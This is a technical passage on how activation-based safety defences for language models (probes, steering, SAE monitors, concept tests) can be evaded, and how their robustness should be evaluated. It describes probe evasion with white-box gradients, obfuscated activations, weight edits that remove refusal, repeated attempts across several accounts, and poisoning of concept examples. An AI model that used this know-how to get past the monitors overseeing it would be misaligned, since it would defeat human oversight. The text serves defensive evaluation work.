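A defence based on activations has to specify what it measures, and this also specifies what an attacker must change. To get past a probe, for example, an attacker needs an input $x$ that makes the model give a harmful answer and also satisfies

$$s(x) = w^\top h(x) + b < \tau$$

where $s(x)$ is the probe's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. With black-box access, the attacker sees only whether an attempt worked. With white-box access, they can compute the score and its gradient, which shows how much the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly.

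Knowing a model's internals helps an attacker find a weakness but doesn't create one. Even complete knowledge is useless if no input can defeat the defence, and hiding the internals only slows the search if such an input exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about image classifiers whose gradients mislead standard attacks. The failure of those attacks doesn't mean that fewer images can fool the classifier.

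Whether an input can pass a probe and still cause the harmful behaviour depends on how closely the probe's score tracks the cause of that behaviour. Suppose a probe flags any activation whose first coordinate is above 2, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 2.5. The activations (2.6, 0.4) and (1.9, 1.1) both add up to 3, so both produce the harmful answer, but the probe flags only the first. If the harmful answer required a first coordinate above 2, the probe would flag every activation that produced it.

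### What evasion costs

Most attackers can change only words or pixels, so an edit that lowers a monitor's score may also spoil the request. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can get harmful behaviour past many kinds of activation monitor by disguising the activations, but the disguise made a model worse at writing correct database code.

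Evading a defence can make the model less capable, which matters most when the harmful task is difficult. Someone who wants an insulting poem loses little, while someone who needs working code may get nothing useful. Anthropic found that one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions by more than half. Evasion can also take more computation, as it did in Derya and Sunar's own test of RTV. But attackers can reduce both the capability loss and the computation as they find better methods, so a developer can't treat either as fixed.

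### Three levels of access

An attacker who can edit a model has far more control over it than one who can only chat with it. Between them is an attacker who has a copy of an open model and knows the defence, but is targeting a service that another company runs on the same model.

| Attacker's access | What it allows | Defences that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sending messages and learning from the replies | Probes, steering, safety training and account bans |
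| Open weights and a known defence, but someone else runs the target | Testing prompts in private before sending any | The same defences, though private testing weakens all of them |
| Ability to edit the weights | Leaving out probes and steering, and retraining the model | Only safety training that survives the edits |

Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that attackers know how a defence works, a rule that security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Developers may still keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided that it is easy to replace if it leaks and that attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

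A probe's weights don't meet these conditions well. Training a new probe takes little compute, but it may be almost the same as the old one, just as refusal directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt were nearly identical. An attacker can also learn something about where the threshold lies from each refusal.

At the second level, the company still controls the probe, the steering and the accounts, so the attacker can't remove them. But the attacker can discard failed prompts without the company seeing them. A defence tested only against chat users may therefore fail against this attacker. As Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse isn't true.

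Some papers on these defences exclude attackers who can alter a network's weights, on the grounds that no defence can stop an attacker without limits. This is reasonable for a classifier on a company's server, but anyone who downloads a model can edit its weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that such an edit can permanently remove refusal, and the tests of ReFAT and DeepRefusal covered only one kind of edit. For a model that could do serious harm, the decision to release the weights therefore matters more than any defence built on activations.

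### Why repeated attempts matter

A low attack success rate can give false comfort if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Over 300 attempts it is about 95%.

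Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. But an average success rate of 1% could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the others never do, so repeating a failed request would be pointless. An evaluation with only one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases.

A service can also respond to the pattern of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate. The hypothetical developer bans accounts, reports some users to law enforcement, and adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for both the assistant and its classifiers. Kramár and colleagues suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users.

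Suppose 1% of an attacker's attempts succeed unnoticed, 50% trigger an alarm, and the rest fail without one. If the service bans an account at its first alarm, the chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.50} \approx 2\%$$

however many attempts they planned. If the ban comes at the third alarm, the chance is $1 - (0.50/0.51)^3$, or about 6%. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts under the three-alarm rule has a 70% chance of at least one success, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new account. It also disappears if the attacker can make the failed attempts on a private copy.

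Banning at the first alarm would be unfair to ordinary users. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one alarm but only about a 1.4% chance of three or more. But false alarms probably cluster among people such as security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles misuse, so a person would still need to review cases before a ban.

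### Misleading the tools that read concepts

Attackers can also interfere with the examples a defender uses to define a concept. Suppose pictures of stripes have an average activation of (3, 1) and random pictures average (1, 1), so the difference-in-means vector is (2, 0). If someone alters the striped pictures so that their average becomes (1, 3), the vector becomes (0, 2). The new vector is at right angles to the original, so readings along it no longer measure stripes.

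Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that hard-to-notice changes to pictures can distort the results of TCAV, the concept test from 2017. They altered sets of 40 striped pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, and left the classifier, the now-dated InceptionV1, unchanged. TCAV's score for how much stripes matter to the label "zebra" fell from 0.66–0.90 to 0.17–0.44 across the four layers tested. A user who trusted the test would have concluded that the classifier relied on stripes much less than it did.

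The same approach could create a false association. Small changes to pictures of corgis made TCAV identify "corgi" as an important concept for recognising honeycombs.

Brown and Kvinge say that such methods are brittle even under random noise. Their detailed results support this mainly at one layer, where noise lowered the zebra score from 0.90 to 0.62. At the other three layers, it lowered the score by 0.08 or less.

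An attacker may not need access to the defender's model. Pictures altered to mislead the test on InceptionV1 also lowered the scores for two other types of classifier, except in one part of one of them. But the attacker must change the concept pictures before the defender uses them. This is most plausible when many teams reuse the same public collection. A defender can guard against it by keeping a trusted copy.

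SAE readings can go wrong even if nobody has interfered with the SAE. Li and colleagues changed a single token and measured how many of the most active SAE features remained among the most active. Only about 20% to 30% remained when the change was chosen to mislead, compared with 66% to 73% when a word was replaced with a synonym.

Replacing words with synonyms never switched any of the selected individual features on or off, but adversarial changes could switch off about 90% of those chosen as targets. A monitor that tracks a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features might therefore seem reliable in everyday use but fail under attack.

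Linear probes that read the language model's activations directly missed at most 4.5 percentage points more examples of the relevant concept after the deliberate changes. Li and colleagues had chosen those changes to mislead the SAE, not the probes, so the result doesn't show that the probes were robust.

### A traffic light beside a bee

An accurate tool for interpreting a network can also help attackers. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to find visible patterns that changed the labels given by ResNet50, an older image classifier. Unlike the faint noise in many adversarial examples, these patterns contained things a person could describe. For instance, the patterns that made the classifier label bees as flies contained colourful balls.

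The team guessed that the classifier associated a bee next to colourful balls with the label "fly". They tested this by pasting an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier had labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% confidence, but it labelled the altered one "fly" with 97% confidence.

A developer who discovers this mistake can look for similar ones and add suitable pictures to the training data. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial training helped against their attacks. An attacker who learns of the mistake can exploit it by putting a traffic light in a picture, without the white-box access the team needed to find the weakness.

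Some of the generated patterns also worked in the physical world. The team printed the ten most effective of 100 patterns and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The classifier's confidence in the intended wrong label averaged 31% but varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

The pasted-object results show that this kind of analysis can find exploitable weaknesses, but not how common they are. People had to interpret the patterns and choose the objects, and the published examples for each combination are the six most affected of 50 photographs.

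### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should first report the attacker it assumes, which Carlini and colleagues describe in terms of goals, knowledge and capabilities. A team might state, for example, that the attacker wants a detailed harmful answer, knows how the probe works, and can change prompts but not weights. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether a later attack disproves the team's claim or uses access that the claim excluded.

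A defence should also be tested against an attacker who knows about it and tries to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 12 published defences withstood strong attacks adapted to them, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Even a large number of random tests can miss a failure that an attacker could find. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker may find one much more easily because they search deliberately.

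A low attack success rate means little unless the evaluation also reports how hard the attackers tried. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of search steps doesn't make an attack more successful. They also recommend giving the attacker increasing freedom to alter the input until the attack always works. If it still fails when almost any change is allowed, the attack is probably faulty. For human testers, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* plots the number of harmful requests each person fulfils against the time they spend evading the safeguards. This is more informative than a single percentage because it shows whether spending more time gets more requests fulfilled.

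An attacker who can choose between methods can succeed more often than the average for each method suggests. Suppose one attack works on requests 1 to 4 out of ten, and another works on requests 5 to 8. Each has a success rate of 40%, but someone who can use both succeeds on 80% of the requests. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend recording the most successful attack for each example before averaging.

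The evaluation also has to include harmless inputs, since a detector that flags everything stops every attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how a detector's errors on harmless inputs change with its threshold. An operator can then look up the detection rate at a false positive rate the service could tolerate. The harmless inputs should resemble real traffic, including difficult cases such as legitimate questions about computer security.

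A team other than the designers should test the defence. The designers may stop looking for attacks once their own fail, and a second team may then find a stronger one, as happened with JBShield. Releasing the code and trained model makes such checks much easier. Carlini and colleagues mention one re-evaluation of several defences in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.
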